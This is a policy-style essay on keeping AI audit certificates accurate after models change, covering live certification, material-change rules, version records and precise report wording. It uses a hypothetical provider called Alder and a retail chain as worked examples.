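Brundage and colleagues propose live certification, in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on and explains which changes count as material. Somebody keeps the record of those conditions up to date. After a material change, the certificate gets a flag or a lower rating until a review is complete. They also mention time-limited certificates as an alternative, and Alder's report uses both.

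One proposal is for the company to tell the auditor about changes in advance. This should work well for planned releases, but Alder risks part of its certificate every time it reports a change. The contract should therefore penalize hiding a change more than reporting it. For example, a reported change could suspend only the finding it affects, while an unreported one could suspend the whole certificate. The auditor should also resubmit test requests regularly, because Alder may not notice all its own changes.

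As under Common Criteria, the developer should not have the final say on whether a change is material, so the auditor should decide. But an auditor who charges for each review has a reason to call too many changes material, and Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting. A fixed annual fee for reviews would remove that incentive. The flag should appear as soon as Alder reports the change, before anyone debates whether it is material. If the auditor hasn't decided within, say, ten working days, the finding should expire.

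To make that decision, the auditor must be able to rerun the tests. Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluation requires freedom from undue influence and the ability to repeat tests and keep assessing over time. They report that Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new fraud and phishing tasks for an international testing exercise in 2025, but they found no documented right for the institute to rerun the tests or reuse the material. An auditor in that position could sign a report but could not keep a live certificate up to date. Alder's contract should therefore guarantee access until the certificate expires.

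Readers also have to find out that something has changed. An insurer that downloaded the report in April won't see a flag that the auditor adds in May. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body run a public tracker that shows each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions, and that changes when the company's systems do. Until one exists, the auditor could keep a status page, print its address on the first page of the report and email registered readers.

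The status page should keep its old entries, because an insurer with a claim from April needs to know which findings applied in April. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models similarly requires developers who sign it to update a model's documentation for new versions and keep the old documentation until ten years after the model went on the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The public summary that Brundage and colleagues propose should include the validity conditions as well as the scope, assurance level and conclusions, because most buyers will never see the full report.

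Live certification is easier for Alder than for the retail chain. Alder is the auditor's client and controls its own models, but the chain's provider has no contract with the chain's auditor and may report nothing. The chain's auditor should therefore choose conditions the chain can check itself, such as its own prompt, its pass mark and the answers to a fixed set of test applications.

### Three events after the report

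Suppose Alder makes three changes in the months after the audit.

| Event | What readers can no longer apply | What they can still apply |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May: Alder adds a line to Alder 4's system prompt, telling it to help more with security code | The finding about Alder 4 | The findings about Alder 4 Mini, Alder 3, the variants and the internal models |
| 3 June: Alder retires Alder 3 and redirects its identifier to Alder 4 Mini | The finding about Alder 3 | The findings about Alder 4 Mini, the variants and the internal models |
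| 20 June: staff start using a third internal model, a version of Alder 5 Preview with extra training in computer security | The finding about internal models | The findings about Alder 4 Mini and the variants |

All the findings about March remain true. If somebody used Alder 4 in an attack on 20 March, the insurer can still consult the result for that model.

The redirected identifier is the least obvious case because a customer who requests Alder 3 after 3 June gets answers from Alder 4 Mini, which the auditor tested and passed. But Alder may still attach Alder 3's system prompt and filters to those requests, and the auditor never tested that combination. The customer can rely on the result for Alder 4 Mini only if Alder confirms that the whole configuration matches the one in Annex A.

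The new internal model doesn't affect the public models unless it can change them. If Alder lets it edit the code that serves customers, the auditor should check the public models' weights and filters against Annex A more often, but the findings about those models stand until the weights or filters differ from Annex A.

If Alder 4 receives 60% of the requests to the public models, Alder 4 Mini 25% and Alder 3 15%, the certificate covers 40% of requests after 12 May and 25% after 3 June. The auditor should publish that share on the status page. A single certificate for everything would have ended on 12 May because of one line in one prompt, and Alder would have had strong reason to argue that the line didn't matter.

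### A version record with every response

Facchini wants providers to attach a version record to every response. A customer who stores these records can tell which past decisions an audit covers. Suppose the retail chain learns on 31 May that its provider replaced Small 3 on 12 May. The records let the chain pick out the 550 or so applications that the new version scored, which it might not otherwise be able to identify, and have recruiters read them again.

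Facchini cites work by Rai and colleagues, who want a log of every change to data, models or decision rules that affects fairness. An organisation can log the changes it makes itself. The chain, for example, can log its prompt edits, but it depends on the provider for the model version.

A version record would show Alder's customers the redirect of 3 June, because responses to requests for Alder 3 would carry Alder 4 Mini's version. A record that named only the model would not show the new system prompt of 12 May, so each response should also carry a fingerprint of the configuration. Neither would show the new internal model, which doesn't respond to customers. A version record is therefore a good way to check the conditions for public models, but the auditor still needs access logs for the internal ones.

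### Too many conditions, or too few

A buyer might object that a conclusion with so many conditions is useless. The insurer wanted to know whether to cover Alder, but the conclusion it received was four paragraphs long and had an annex. Interviews by Staufer and colleagues support this worry, finding that policymakers have limited time and technical understanding and often read evaluation reports only at a high level.

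The auditor can answer much of this objection by putting the current status in the first line: "This conclusion is in force for Alder 4 Mini. It ended for Alder 4 on 12 May and for Alder 3 on 3 June." Someone who buys only Alder 4 Mini can stop reading there, because the auditor is checking the conditions on the buyer's behalf.

The auditor should include a condition in the report only if its failure could change a reader's decision and somebody could notice it. "Provided that the model continues to perform as expected" fails the second test because it doesn't specify anything that anyone could check, and it mainly protects the auditor.

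Each condition should apply only to the findings that depend on it. Suppose every condition independently has a 3% chance of failing in a given month. A conclusion that depends on ten conditions has a 74% chance of lasting one month and a 40% chance of lasting three months. For a finding that depends on only three of those conditions, the chances are 91% and 76%.

Precise conditions also help a regulator. Anyone with the records can check whether the system prompt still matched Annex A after Alder's change of 12 May, whereas lawyers can argue for months about whether that change was "substantial".

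A plain pass misleads in some cases but not all. For a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers with locked settings, "This installation passed on 31 March" is accurate and easy to understand. A plain pass for a rented model is much more likely to mislead, because the reader will naturally assume that it applies to whatever the provider serves today.

Reporting only a pass also makes different audits look alike. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), argues that clear, consistent and appropriately scoped reporting helps regulators, companies and consumers compare systems. If one developer passes an audit of three models and another passes an audit of only its safest model, a buyer who sees only the two passes can't tell that the audits differed.

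A long list of conditions can also mislead, because it may suggest that the auditor has thought of everything that could go wrong. For example, no condition in Alder's report covers a fault in the computers that run its models. The expiry date limits how long such an omission can do harm.

### Wording that reveals a badly scoped audit

Readers can often spot a badly scoped audit from a single sentence in the report.

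| Wording in the report | What is wrong with it | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Alder's AI is safe" | It has no object, criterion or date | "In March 2027, alder-4-0127 met the criterion in section 2" |
| "We tested Alder 4" | The name may cover several versions, prompts and filters | "We tested alder-4-0127 in the configuration in Annex A" |
| "We tested the latest version" | Its meaning changes with the next release | Give the identifier and the test dates |
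| "As of the date of this report" | The auditor may have signed weeks after the last test | Give the dates of the first and last tests |
| "The findings extend to fine-tuned variants" | It treats a sample, or the parent model, as if it were every variant | "None of the 15 variants we tested failed; up to 5 of the 40 could" |
| "The chat app was out of scope" | The reader can't tell whether the client refused access | Add the reason |
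| "Alder has no other internal models" | It presents the client's word as the auditor's finding | "Alder's managers told us there were no others, and we found none in the access logs" |
| "Valid until a material change" | It doesn't define "material" or say who decides | List the changes and name the person who decides |

Brundage and colleagues support careful reporting, but the sample conclusion they give for their lowest assurance level leaves out which version the auditor tested, when, and whether the filters were on. It is only a short illustration, but a few more words would be enough to include these details: "From 1 to 21 March 2027, using the API with all filters on, we found no evidence that alder-4-0127 could reliably help with novel cyberattacks."
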